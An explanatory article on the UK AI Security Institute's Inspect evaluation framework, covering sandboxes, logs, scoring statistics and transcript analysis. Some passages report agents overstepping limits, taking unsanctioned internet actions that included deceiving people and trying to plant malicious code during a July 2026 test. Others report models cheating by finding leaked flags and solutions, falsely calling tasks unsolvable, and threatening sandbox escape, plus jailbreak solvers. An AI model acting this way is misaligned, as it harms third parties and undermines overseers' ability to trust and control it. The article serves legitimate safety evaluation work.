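# Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for evaluating AI models

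## What is Inspect, and why did the UK government build it?

Inspect is a free, open-source Python framework for testing AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, released it in May 2024 and now develops it together with Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Researchers use Inspect to put questions or jobs to a model, collect what the model does with them and turn the results into a score. It can run a quiz of one-line questions, and it can also run a test in which the model works through many steps at a command line. (Until 14 February 2025 AISI's name was the AI Safety Institute, and the early documents about Inspect use that name.)

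### Why test results were hard to share

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a published set of questions with reference answers, so that different people can test different models on the same questions. Someone still has to write the software that words each prompt, sends it to the model, finds the answer in the reply and averages the marks. The choices made at each of these steps affect the score.

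Meta's LLaMA 65B, for example, has two published scores, 63.7 and 48.8, on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to the testing software, since the model and the benchmark were the same.

The wording of the prompt alone can change a model's score. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) gave five models the science questions of a benchmark called ARC in two common styles. One lists the options with letters and asks for a letter. The other leaves out the list and checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation. Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% without the list and 81.3% with it, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, so no fixed correction would convert one laboratory's scores into another's.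 The method of averaging also affects the result. Pooling all of MMLU's questions gives a score several percentage points away from the average of its 57 subject scores.

Results tables seldom show which choices the testers made. Batzner and colleagues gathered results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks and found 31 different reporting formats. Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, appeared in 23% of records on average across those formats.

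Effort was also being wasted. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, a November 2024 post, J.J. Allaire, the engineer who created Inspect, complained that benchmark code was kept inside separate organisations. Teams repeated each other's work without outside review, and people in the field ran fewer evaluations than they wanted.

Shared testing programs existed before Inspect. Biderman and colleagues had spent three years developing lm-eval, and HELM was also in wide use. Both mainly ran the kind of benchmark described above, made up of questions with checkable answers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also needed to test what models could do. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe the most advanced systems are. *Case Study* (Allaire, 2024) lists the risks it had in mind: cyberattacks,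 chemical and biological dangers, and systems acting autonomously. A multiple-choice test can show whether a model knows about hacking, but testing whether it can break into a computer requires giving it a computer to use.

### From RStudio to AISI

Allaire previously worked on tools for data scientists. He founded RStudio, the company that made the RStudio editor for the R programming language and was later renamed Posit (Allaire and Wickham (2022), *RStudio is becoming Posit*). He also worked on Quarto, an open-source system that turns text and code into finished documents, including Inspect's manual. According to Husain's notes on a talk by Allaire (Husain (2025), *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*), Allaire built Inspect during a sabbatical with AISI to make evaluations reproducible, especially the large ones that AISI runs on frontier models. By late 2024 he was a Staff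 Engineer at AISI and led Inspect.

The list of releases in the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) begins on 3 April 2024. The UK AI Safety Institute launched Inspect publicly on 10 May with a press release, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024). Officials said Inspect was intended for start-ups, academics, AI developers and other governments, and that their aim was "a consistent approach to AI safety evaluations around the world". They also said that no state-backed body had released such a platform before. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, hoped that other safety institutes and universities would build on Inspect. He presented the release as a way of giving back to open projects such as Pythia and OLMo, whose makers had published their training data and evaluation code.

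Inspect has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the software, including commercially, as long as they keep the copyright notice. Allaire gave trust and wide participation as the reasons for making it open source. He thinks sceptical policymakers won't trust the results unless outsiders can read the code and check the methods.

The hope of worldwide consistency has only partly come true. Two years after the launch, Batzner and colleagues reported that Inspect, HELM and lm-eval still produced incompatible result files, and they wrote converters for all three.

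AISI now develops Inspect with Meridian Labs, and the official guide, the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, credits both. Allaire has moved from AISI to Meridian Labs. In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* introduced him as "creator of Inspect and founder at Meridian Labs". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described Meridian Labs as an AI evaluation nonprofit in May 2026, when it was handing over Petri, its set of alignment tests, to the organization. Anthropic listed Inspect among the tools that Petri would join there. The code remains in a UK government account on GitHub, the package page gives AISI as the author, and more than 240 people had contributed by June 2026.

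### One question, followed to its score

In Inspect, a task defines an evaluation and has three parts: a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset contains samples, which are individual test items. Each sample usually has an input for the model and a target, which is either the right answer or guidance for grading. The solver is the code that gives the input to the model and produces an answer, and the scorer judges the result.

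AISI's tutorial has a small dataset of computer-security questions, one of which asks about cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser. Cut down to that question, and without the lines that load the software, a task looks like this:

```python
@task
def security_quiz():
    return Task(
        dataset=[Sample(
            input="What attributes should I set on cookies for strong security?",
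            target="secure samesite and httponly",
        )],
        solver=generate(),
        scorer=model_graded_fact(),
    )
```

The solver here is `generate()`, the simplest one, which sends the input to the model once and keeps the reply. Suppose the model replies, "Use HttpOnly, Secure and SameSite=Strict." That is right, but a program comparing it with the target letter by letter would mark it wrong, because the order and punctuation differ. The scorer therefore passes the reply and the target to a grader model, which judges whether the reply contains the facts in the target. The sample scores 1 if the verdict is "correct" and 0 otherwise.

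Accuracy is the average of those ones and zeros. With a single sample, it can only be 0 or 1. If the dataset held twenty questions and the grader accepted fifteen of the answers, the accuracy would be 0.75. In Inspect, a number that summarizes many samples is called a metric.

The task does not name the model to be tested. Whoever runs it supplies the name on the command line, so moving from an OpenAI model to an Anthropic one changes a few characters:

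```
inspect eval security_quiz.py --model openai/gpt-6-luna
inspect eval security_quiz.py --model anthropic/claude-sonnet-4-6
```

The user also needs an access key for each company and, usually, that company's Python package. Inspect handles the differences between more than 20 providers, and it can also run models on the user's own machine.

By default, Inspect uses the model being tested as the grader, so the second of those two commands changes both the model being tested and the grader. A difference between the two scores could then come from either change. Adding `--model-role grader=google/gemini-2.5-pro` to both commands gives both models the same grader, which the comparison requires.

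### Replacing one call with an agent

The solver can be far more than one call. An agent is a model that works over many steps and uses tools, and Inspect accepts an agent wherever it accepts a solver. To let the model look things up before it answers the cookie question, the author changes one line of the task:

```python
        solver=react(tools=[web_search()]),
```

The built-in `react()` agent runs a loop in which the model reasons about what to do, calls a tool and reads the result, repeating until it submits an answer. The samples stay the same, and the same scorer grades the answer. For a hacking exercise, the author would replace the web search with a command line and add a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent's commands run. Inspect can also use an outside product such as Claude Code or Codex CLI as the solver.

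The arrangement makes it cheap to vary one thing at a time. AISI has used this for safety tests: Husain describes an internal AISI package of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's refusals, each written as a solver. A tester slots one in ahead of the model call and sees whether the answers change. (The package also marks a limit to Allaire's argument about trust. Anyone can read how Inspect works, but AISI runs some components on it that outsiders cannot see.)

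A new solver changes what the score measures, though. The cookie quiz tests what the model knows when the solver is `generate()`, but adding web search turns it into a test of whether the model can find the answer. The choice of agent also affects the score, in ways that are hard to predict. On CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark for agents, Batzner and colleagues compared two agent programs, Claude Code and CORE-Agent, each driving two versions of Anthropic's Opus model. Claude Code cost less with both versions, but its accuracy was substantially higher than CORE-Agent's with one version and lower with the other. An agent test therefore measures the model and the agent program together, and quoting its score for the model alone is misleading.

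### What Inspect leaves to its users

Biderman and colleagues call lm-eval an orchestration library, meaning that it should run any benchmark on any model reliably and leave users to decide which benchmarks matter. The description fits Inspect too. Users have to interpret an accuracy of 0.75 on the security quiz themselves, because the task's author chose the questions and may have chosen trivial ones. Inspect also has no threshold above which a model counts as dangerous. Someone has to argue for such a threshold from knowledge of attackers, defences and what people can already do without AI.

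Inspect can't guarantee good marking either. Biderman and colleagues point out that, across the field, the same idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising this are the very models under test. Inspect makes it easy to add or swap a model grader like the one in the cookie example, but that grader can still misjudge whether two wordings mean the same thing.

AISI's engineers published their Engineering Playbook because large-scale testing needs more than Inspect. A team also needs somewhere to run untrusted code, a way to audit its calls to model companies, and computers powerful enough to host large models. In the engineers' experience, every team that attempted serious evaluation had been building this infrastructure from scratch.

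Ready-made tests come from Inspect Evals, a library of more than 200 evaluations that run on Inspect. The two are easy to confuse, partly because Inspect's home page lists the library among its own features, but they are separate packages with separate version numbers. The library reached version 0.30.0 on 23 November 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), and Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.22.0* lists a London nonprofit as its maintainer. People can write private tests in Inspect without using Inspect Evals, but running a benchmark from the library requires both, so an odd score could come from a fault in either.

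Inspect changes every few days. In mid-November 2026, the newest version in the UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) was 0.3.287, dated 31 October, the eleventh release since 6 October. Most entries fix faults or add support for new models, but some affect scores. Before version 0.3.277, two of the built-in scorers that compare text, `exact()` and `f1()`, gave full marks whenever clean-up left the target empty. Version 0.3.278 changed the order in which some tests present text and images to the model, and the developers warned that results might change when those tests were rerun. Two teams that both report "an Inspect score" may therefore have used software that behaves differently, so they need to give the versions of both Inspect and the test.

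## How does Inspect isolate, record and score a test?

When a model needs to run a command, it produces text that names a tool and its arguments, and another program has to run the command. In an agent test, Inspect runs these commands in a sandbox so that they can't damage the tester's machine.

### One command and its result

An example in *Sandboxing*, a page of AISI's Inspect manual, shows the order of events in a test. Its only sample asks whether the current directory contains the file `bar.txt`. The target answer is "Yes", and the model has one tool, `list_files()`.

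Inspect first starts a new Docker container for the sample. A container is a group of processes with its own files, isolated from the rest of the machine but sharing its kernel, the core of the operating system. Inspect then copies `bar.txt` into the new container. If the author had supplied a setup script, Inspect would run it next.

Inspect then sends the question to the model. The model isn't in the container. It usually runs on its developer's servers, and Inspect calls it from an ordinary Python process outside the sandbox. The model replies with a request to use `list_files()` on the current directory. The tool's code also runs in Inspect's process, and only one line of it reaches into the container:

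```python
result = await sandbox().exec(["ls", dir])
```

The container runs `ls`, which lists files, and Inspect passes the output back to the model. The model answers "Yes". The scorer, `includes()`, looks for the target anywhere in the reply, finds it, and gives the sample a score of 1. As the test runs, Inspect logs the question, the tool call, its output and the score. It removes the container when the task ends.

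Inspect treats some failures as part of the test. If the model requests a directory that doesn't exist, the tool returns the error message and the model can try another path. If Inspect loses its connection to the container, it doesn't report the failure to the model, and the sample ends in an error.

Other problems are less visible. When a command prints more than 10 MB, the built-in sandboxes keep only the end of the output and still report success. A sandbox may also repeat a command that has timed out, so one that adds a line to a file could add it twice. Authors can turn these repeats off.

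Every sample gets its own sandbox, even when the author defines the sandbox once for the whole task, so files left by one sample can't affect another. A sandbox can contain several machines. In a hacking exercise, for example, the author might give the agent one container and put the secret file in another, named `victim`.

*The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, an August 2025 post by AISI, gives security as one reason for keeping Inspect outside the sandbox, because nothing happens in the sandbox unless Inspect starts it. The post also warns that an agent might still use what it sends back to attack Inspect's own code. According to AISI, a similar flaw was fixed in October 2026 with version 0.3.281. Before then, reading a file from a Docker sandbox could make Inspect unpack an agent-controlled archive on the host machine, or fill the host's disk.

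### Containers and virtual machines

The toolkit has three sandbox plugins, for Docker, Kubernetes and Proxmox. Inspect also supports Vagrant, another way of running virtual machines.

| Sandbox | What separates the agent from the host | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Docker | Containers on one machine | Getting started, including tests with several containers |
| Kubernetes | Containers on a cluster of machines | Complex environments that grow and shrink with demand |
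| Proxmox or Vagrant | Virtual machines, each with its own operating system | High-risk tests, for which AISI recommends Proxmox |

Inspect includes support for Docker. Support for other sandboxes comes in separate packages, including ones for the cloud services Daytona and Modal and for NVIDIA's OpenShell. The `local` option provides no sandbox and runs the agent's commands with access to the tester's own files.

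Containers share the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let an agent escape. A virtual machine puts another operating system between the agent and the host, but it uses more memory and starts more slowly. AISI warns that a capable model may gain full administrator rights inside its container, so giving the agent an account with few rights isn't a substitute for a virtual machine. In March 2026 AISI released SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out.

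Escape is only one of the things a tester has to prevent. AISI classifies isolation along three axes:

- **Tooling** covers which tools the model has and whether it can run code.
- **Host** covers how well the sandbox stops the model from escaping to the machine underneath or compromising it.
- **Network** covers which outside systems the model can reach, including the internet.

A sandbox can be strong on one axis and weak on another. For example, a virtual machine with an open internet connection protects the tester's computer but not other people's. Shared folders are a weak point on the host axis, because an agent that can write to a folder on the host might change the sandbox's configuration file there and give the next sample more privileges. Since version 0.3.280, Docker sandboxes have blocked writable host folders unless the author explicitly allows them.

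The axes don't cover everything an agent might learn from inside a sandbox. In April 2026 AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

### How the network block can disappear

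If the author supplies no Docker Compose file, which describes the containers and their settings, Inspect generates one. The generated file includes the line `network_mode: none`, which cuts the container off from every network. An author's own file replaces the generated one completely, and Docker Compose allows outgoing internet connections by default. Suppose an author wants more memory and writes this:

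```yaml
services:
  default:
    image: python:3.12-bookworm
    command: tail -f /dev/null
    mem_limit: 4gb
```

The container now has 4 GB of memory and internet access. The author must add `network_mode: none` to block the network again. AISI recommends an internal network for exercises where containers must reach each other but nothing else.

The block applies only to processes in the container. Inspect's own process needs the internet to call the model. The code for custom tools, agents and scorers also runs in that process, and the `web_search()` tool works even when the container is offline. A custom tool that fetches any web page the model requests therefore gives the agent internet access, whatever the Compose file contains.

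### The incident of July 2026

AISI's own testing went wrong on network isolation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models on two simulated computer networks. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, including attempts to deceive people and to get malicious code into a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code. When AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, it had found no resulting real-world harm.

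The runs took place in virtual machines, and no agent escaped from one. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full ability. None of the causes AISI lists is a fault in Inspect. Some prompts contained mistakes that made the exercise appear unsolvable by the intended route, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told them not to use the internet this way. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation live, so its general security monitoring caught the activity only afterwards. AISI also admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable.

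Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. The runs influenced one another, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. Mythos 5's results therefore shouldn't be read as a failure rate of about one in five. Starting each run in a fresh sandbox can't prevent this kind of influence when agents have internet access.

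AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most evaluation activity could resume and that it had made the three changes it promised in August. It had tightened control of internet access, introduced monitoring of evaluations as they run, and reassessed the design of the evaluations and their environments. Under the August plan, testers would have to justify internet access each time, the monitoring could block actions as well as flag them, and extra checks would confirm that the agent could solve the task as intended.

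The October announcement covers a first phase of work. In a follow-up on 23 October, AISI (2026) wrote that evaluation environments must prevent harm even if models behave unexpectedly. That seems the right standard, and there is no reason to relax it for newer models. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did, this time in simulations.

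### What a log holds

To find out what the agents had done in July, AISI's staff searched the transcripts automatically and then had experts analyse them. Inspect writes a log for every task it runs, including those that fail or that the user interrupts. According to AISI's *Log Files*, a log contains:

- the run's status, with details of the error if it failed
- the task, model, start time, solvers and generation settings
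- every sample, with its input, target, output, score and sequence of events
- the metrics, and the number of tokens (pieces of text) that the model read and wrote
- any tags and notes, with a history of later changes to them

An interrupted run can leave a log that covers only some of the samples, so the log's status is worth checking first. Users can browse logs in a viewer or load them into Python. The default file format uses about an eighth of the space of plain text, which helps because logs can reach several gigabytes.

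Inspect's logs can be incomplete. By default, they keep the raw exchange with the model's provider only for the first few calls and for calls that fail. The option `--log-model-api` keeps the exchange for every call. Software faults have also affected the logs. The UK AI Security Institute notes that before version 0.3.284, a logged message could change if the agent edited it later in the run. Version 0.3.286, released on 28 October 2026, fixed a flaw that had let agents' commands bypass the transcript. Anyone relying on an older log should check which version produced it.

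People sometimes need to correct a score, for instance after finding a bug in the grader. Inspect's `edit_score()` function takes the new value, the name of the person making the change and the reason. The score's history keeps the original value and every later edit. Inspect recalculates the metrics and adds the edit to the sample's events, and the user then saves the log.

This lets a team see who changed what and why, but it can't prove to an outsider that nobody tampered with the file. An editor can enter any name as the author, and AISI warns that whoever wrote a log controls every field in it.

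### Running a test again

Two commands extract a run's configuration from its log and start the run again:

```
inspect log export-config logs/quiz.eval > run.yaml
inspect eval --run-config run.yaml
```

The exported file covers the task, the model, any separate grader, the generation settings, the solver and the evaluation settings. A second run with identical settings may still give a different score, because models usually generate text partly at random and a provider may have changed the model it offers under the same name.

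The container may have changed too. Docker makes a container from a template called an image, and Inspect by default uses the image labelled `python:3.12-bookworm`. The image's publisher can move that label to a newer image at any time. An agent that relied on a program in the old image might then fail, or find the job easier. Authors can prevent this by giving the image's digest, a fingerprint of its exact contents, but they then have to change the digest themselves to receive security updates.

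A separate command, `inspect eval-retry`, finishes an interrupted run. It keeps the completed samples, runs the rest and writes a new log. It matches old samples to new ones by their identifiers, so it can match the wrong samples if the test's author shuffled them with a tool outside Inspect and relied on automatic numbering.

Retrying or rescoring a log runs code named in the log, so AISI advises doing either only with logs from a trusted source. Viewing and editing are safer because they don't run that code by default.

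### Text matching and grader models

AISI's *Scoring* lists built-in scorers for text matching, multiple choice, mathematics, model grading, and perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text. For open questions, evaluators mainly choose between text matching and a grader model.

Text matching takes little compute and always gives the same reply the same score, but it would have marked the correct answer about cookies wrong. A grader model can accept such an answer, though it requires another model call and may score some replies incorrectly.

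In the file example, neither method would detect a model that guessed "Yes" without listing the directory, because both check only the final reply. An author can show the grader the whole conversation or write a scorer that inspects the sandbox. Inspecting the sandbox is better for many agent tasks. For example, if the task was to repair a program, the scorer can run the program instead of relying on what the agent claims about it.

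How Inspect scores a reply it can't parse depends on which model wrote it. If a task tells the tested model to end with a line in a set format and it doesn't, the text-matching scorers `pattern()` and `answer()` mark the reply wrong, even if it contains the right answer. The score therefore partly measures whether the model follows instructions. If Inspect can't parse a grader model's verdict, it leaves the sample unscored, because the fault is in the grading. The built-in graders don't retry.

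### Which samples count?

Accuracy averages only the samples that received a score, so missing scores change the result. AISI's *Scoring Policy* works through a case with four samples, each attempted once:

| Sample | What happened | Score | Counts towards accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct answer | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | Wrong answer | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | The scorer failed with an error | None | No |
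| 4 | The grader's verdict was unreadable | None | No |

Only samples 1 and 2 count, so accuracy is 1/2. (The user must have told Inspect to continue after errors, because by default it stops the run at the first one.)

Now suppose sample 3 fails earlier, while the model is still working on it, and the user has turned on `score_on_error`. Inspect passes the unfinished result to the scorer, which marks it wrong. Three samples now count and one of them is correct, so accuracy falls to 1/3. Dividing by all four samples would give 1/4.

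Whether an unfinished sample should count depends on why it failed. A network fault has nothing to do with the model's ability, but if the agent crashed the container by filling its memory, a score of zero seems fair. The setting doesn't distinguish between these cases, so somebody has to read the errors.

Leaving samples out can bias the result as well. If a grader tends to produce unreadable verdicts on long answers to the hardest questions, dropping those samples will probably make the model look better than it is. Inspect reports how many samples it scored (two here) and how many it left unscored (one), and records the error in sample 3 separately. A reader needs both counts and the error record to judge the result of 1/2.

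The counts can still hide a missing verdict. If a model attempts a sample twice, and Inspect has one correct score and one unreadable verdict, the default average is 1. Inspect then reports one scored sample and none unscored, although the record of the individual attempts still shows the missing verdict. If the user has asked Inspect to retry after errors, a failure in the scorer can also rerun the whole sample, and the model then produces a new answer.

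By default, a model that refuses to answer a hacking question gets 0, the same as a model that tries and fails. Some scorers label the refusal in the log, but both outcomes lower the accuracy figure equally, so a low score on a dangerous task may show only that the model was unwilling to try.

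## What can be learned from Inspect's records, and what can they not show?

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. On another 100 questions of the same kind, it would probably score a little higher or lower. The standard error estimates the typical gap between the measured accuracy and the accuracy the model would reach on an unlimited supply of such questions. When every score is 0 or 1, the formula needs only the accuracy p and the number of questions n:

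```
SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.6 × 0.4 / 100 ) ≈ 0.049
```

The standard error here is 4.9 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the accuracy, from about 50% to 70%.

### Questions that come in groups

That formula assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose instead that they come in 20 groups of five, and that each group asks about one passage of text. A model that misreads a passage may get all five of its questions wrong, so five related answers carry less information than five unrelated ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error for such tests:

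```
SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )
```

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from the same group, and s̄ is the overall average. The sum counts every such pair in both orders, which makes 20 products per group and 400 in total. If scores within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the products average 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12, so the sum is 48. Dividing by 100² gives 0.0048. Adding the ordinary SE², 0.0024, gives 0.0072, and the square root is about 0.085.

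The standard error rises from 4.9 to 8.5 points, so the 95% interval now runs from about 43% to 77%. The extra term would be zero if there were no correlation, while perfect correlation would make the test only as precise as one with 20 questions.

The correction varies a lot between real tests. In Miller's results for Anthropic models, clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but raised it by only a tenth on another reading test, RACE-H.

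Most of Inspect's built-in scorers report accuracy with the ordinary standard error. AISI's *Scoring Metrics* also describes two confidence intervals. `ci()` calculates an interval either from Student's t distribution, which widens it for small samples, or by resampling the scores. For right-or-wrong scores, AISI recommends `ci_wilson()`, whose limits stay between 0 and 1. If a model gets 20 out of 20, the standard error is zero, which would imply that its accuracy is known with certainty, while the Wilson interval runs from about 84% to 100%.

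Inspect doesn't work out for itself which questions belong together. According to AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*, the clustering option is off by default. The author has to store a group label with each sample and name that label in the task:

```python
metrics=[accuracy(), stderr(cluster="passage")]
```

An author who forgets will publish 4.9 points where 8.5 would be right.

### Comparing two models

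AISI suggests using confidence intervals to check whether two models' results overlap, but overlap is a weak test when both models answered the same questions. Suppose the 100 questions are independent, as before, and a second model gets 70 right. The two models' intervals overlap. If we treat their results as unrelated, the 95% interval for the second model's 10-point lead runs from about −3 to 23, so the models might be equally good.

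Miller recommends subtracting the scores question by question instead. Say both models got 53 questions right, the first alone got 7, and the second alone got 17. The interval for the lead then shrinks to between about 0.6 and 19.4 points, which excludes zero. An Inspect log keeps every sample's score, so an analyst can do this long after the run, but a published table of averages isn't enough. (Neither method allows for a wrong answer key or a badly chosen set of questions.)

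### Several attempts at the same task

Inspect can run a test several times. Each complete pass through the samples is an epoch, and a reducer is the rule that combines a sample's scores from different epochs. If a model solves each task in six of ten attempts, then of the 120 ways to pick three attempts at a task, 4 contain only failures and 20 contain only successes.

| What the reducer measures | Calculation | Result |
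|---|---|---|
| Average success (`mean`, the default) | 6/10 | 60% |
| At least one success in three attempts (`pass_at_3`) | 1 − 4/120 | 97% |
| Success in all three attempts (`pass_k_3`) | 20/120 | 17% |

All three figures come from the same ten attempts. A different model could have the same 60% average by solving 60% of the tasks every time and never solving the rest, but it would score 60% on all three measures.

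An attacker who can easily retry needs only one success, so many tests of dangerous abilities should measure whether a model succeeds at least once. AISI's main statistic for testing models before release does this. For an agent that handles payments, succeeding every time matters more.

Extra attempts also make the average less variable, up to a point. Miller describes a case where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. Two attempts per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four cut it by half. More attempts can't cut it by more than two thirds in this case, because the test still contains the same questions. Inspect normally averages the attempts at each question before computing the standard error. If the user turns this averaging off, ten attempts at one question count as ten questions, and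 the standard error usually comes out too small.

AISI also warns that the default average turns a "no answer" label into 0 before Inspect computes any metrics, so a metric meant to separate refusals from wrong answers needs a different reducer.

### When graders agree

A task can use several grader models. By default, a verdict counts only if more than half of the panel returns it, and otherwise the sample stays unscored. To measure how far the graders agree, the author keeps their separate verdicts, using a reducer called `collect`, and Inspect computes Krippendorff's alpha:

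```
α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance
```

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. Suppose two graders mark 100 answers. Both accept 85, both reject 5, and they split on 10. They agree on 90% of the answers, but since each accepts 90 answers, they would agree on about 82% by chance, so alpha is only about 0.45.

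Even an alpha of 1 wouldn't show that the graders are right, because both could make the same mistake, such as accepting `SameSite=None` as a secure setting for cookies. Models with similar training may well share such mistakes. Checking the graders requires a trusted answer from another source, usually a person, and Inspect can attach human ratings to an existing log for this purpose.

### Why a score is low, or high

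A score alone doesn't show why a model succeeded or failed. In October 2025, AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* described 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 private hacking tasks. In each task, the model had to find a secret string called a flag. One model, anonymised as B4, refused in at least 30% of its attempts. It often typed the refusal into the tool for submitting flags, and it called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI could not tell whether B4 could solve tasks it had never tried.

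Weak prompting may have held back other models. Three models called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the agent program was designed for a call in almost every message. AISI thought better instructions might raise the rate. Broken tools leave more obvious traces, such as "command not found" errors and timeouts. AISI has since found that fixed limits on computing can also lower scores and so understate what agents can do.

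High scores can be misleading too. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found agents searching the web for solutions and flags for Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents must fix real software bugs, some looked up later versions of the code. CAISI had also accidentally left a Cybench flag in a configuration file, where agents found it.

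Models successfully used shortcuts in at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs and 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified logs. Rates this low barely change an average score, but they matter more when a task counts as solved after at least one success, because a single shortcut can then make a hard task count as solved. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it, and that asking the models about it did not reliably reveal it.

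### Inspect Scout and the seven steps

CAISI couldn't read every transcript by hand, so it had AI models do much of the searching. AISI and Meridian Labs built an open-source tool for this kind of work, Inspect Scout. As AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* explains, Scout runs scanners, which are functions that look for something in a transcript and return a structured result. Some scanners match text and others put a question to a model. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* lists other sources it can read besides Inspect's logs, including Claude Code. A simple scanner is short:

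```python
@scanner(messages=["assistant"])
def refusal_keywords():
    return grep_scanner(["dangerous", "not able", "sorry"])
```

The method for using it comes from Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*. They work at AISI, CAISI, Meridian Labs and several other organisations, and they illustrate each step with their own run of Cybench:

1. Define the purpose. The team wanted to know whether anything had made the Cybench results invalid.
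2. Put the logs in a database. They removed empty and incomplete runs.
3. Explore the logs, partly by reading them. Scores were unexpectedly low, and in several attempts the agent had called a key step too dangerous or had stopped halfway. The keyword scanner above found a few such cases but missed refusals in other words.
4. Refine the question until it concerns something visible in a transcript. They settled on refusals.
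5. Develop a scanner. A model read each whole transcript and chose between no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and critical refusal.
6. Validate the scanner. A researcher labelled 400 samples by hand, and the scanner chose the same label for 99.0% of them.
7. Use the results, for example by rerunning the samples that the model refused.

The 99% is less reassuring than it looks, because the team changed the definition of indirect refusal during validation and then compared the scanner with the same labelled samples again. They had noticed that some models gave up and claimed that the task was unsolvable or the container faulty, so they added abandoned tasks of this kind to the definition. Since the samples had helped shape the new definition, they couldn't test it independently. The new definition also mixes up causes that an evaluator needs to separate. An agent that tried honestly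 and got stuck may now count as refusing, and so may one whose container really was broken.

There is no standard way to set up scanners yet. AISI's earlier study got more reliable results from scanning one message at a time, while Dubois and colleagues scanned whole transcripts because a model may refuse at first and comply later. They acknowledge that much current practice is based on informal experience.

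### A run of almost 13 million tokens

Long runs make the problem harder. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, October 2026) presents an open-source package built on Scout that puts a run's events, token use and model-generated labels on one timeline. The team tried it on an agent driven by Claude Opus 4.7 that had to carry out a machine-learning research project and write a paper. The run produced almost 13 million tokens, and sub-agents given work by the main agent generated 89% of them.

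Transect had a model label each of the main agent's 580 outputs with one research activity. Only two were labelled "hypothesising", while 56 were labelled "reflecting". Reviewing and writing up the manuscript took about three quarters of the tokens spent on new work. The agent appears to have put far more effort into polishing the paper than into coming up with ideas.

The labels can't establish whether that is true. Each output could have only one main label, so the count may have missed ideas that came up in the middle of other work. The labelling model read every output five times and gave the same label each time for about 82% of them, so the labels are fairly repeatable. But a model can misapply a category consistently, and nobody had compared the labels with independent human ones. The labelling model was Claude Opus 4.7 again, and Dubois and colleagues warn that graders sometimes favour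 their own output.

Pilditch and colleagues checked the paper's references by looking them up in public registries, a method that relied less on a model's judgement. They could not confirm 18 of the agent's 46 references, even by title, compared with 4 of 69 in the human-written paper on which the project was based. A missing entry doesn't prove that the agent invented the reference, but a reviewer can use the unconfirmed entries as a list to check.

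### Can anyone check a published result?

All of these analyses need the records, and outsiders often don't have them. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) tried in August 2026 to reconstruct past claims about tests in Inspect Evals, the shared library. They examined all 124 evaluation units that met their criteria in one version of the library. For 14 of them, they found enough preserved evidence to recompute a past claim from the original results.

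Seven of the 110 belonged to a small random sample that they studied separately. Among the remaining 103, the main obstacles were:

- in 47 cases, they couldn't tie the source material or results firmly to the claim
- in 35, there were no preserved outputs from different systems on the same questions
- in 9, the grader models' decisions, or the answers they had judged, were missing

The census measures preserved public evidence, not whether the tests run or are correct, so a unit without enough evidence may be an excellent test. Qin and Tong searched the library and the public material linked from it, so private logs may well exist. They did not accept a fresh run as a replacement for missing evidence, because it produces new answers and can't show how an old result came about. A fresh run may still be more useful to someone choosing a model today.

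Much of the missing evidence would take little space to store. For MMIU, an image test with 11,698 questions, the 25.5 GB dataset is public but the models' answers are not. A small file of answers, labelled by question and model, would have been enough. Inspect's logs can hold this information, but somebody has to publish the logs.

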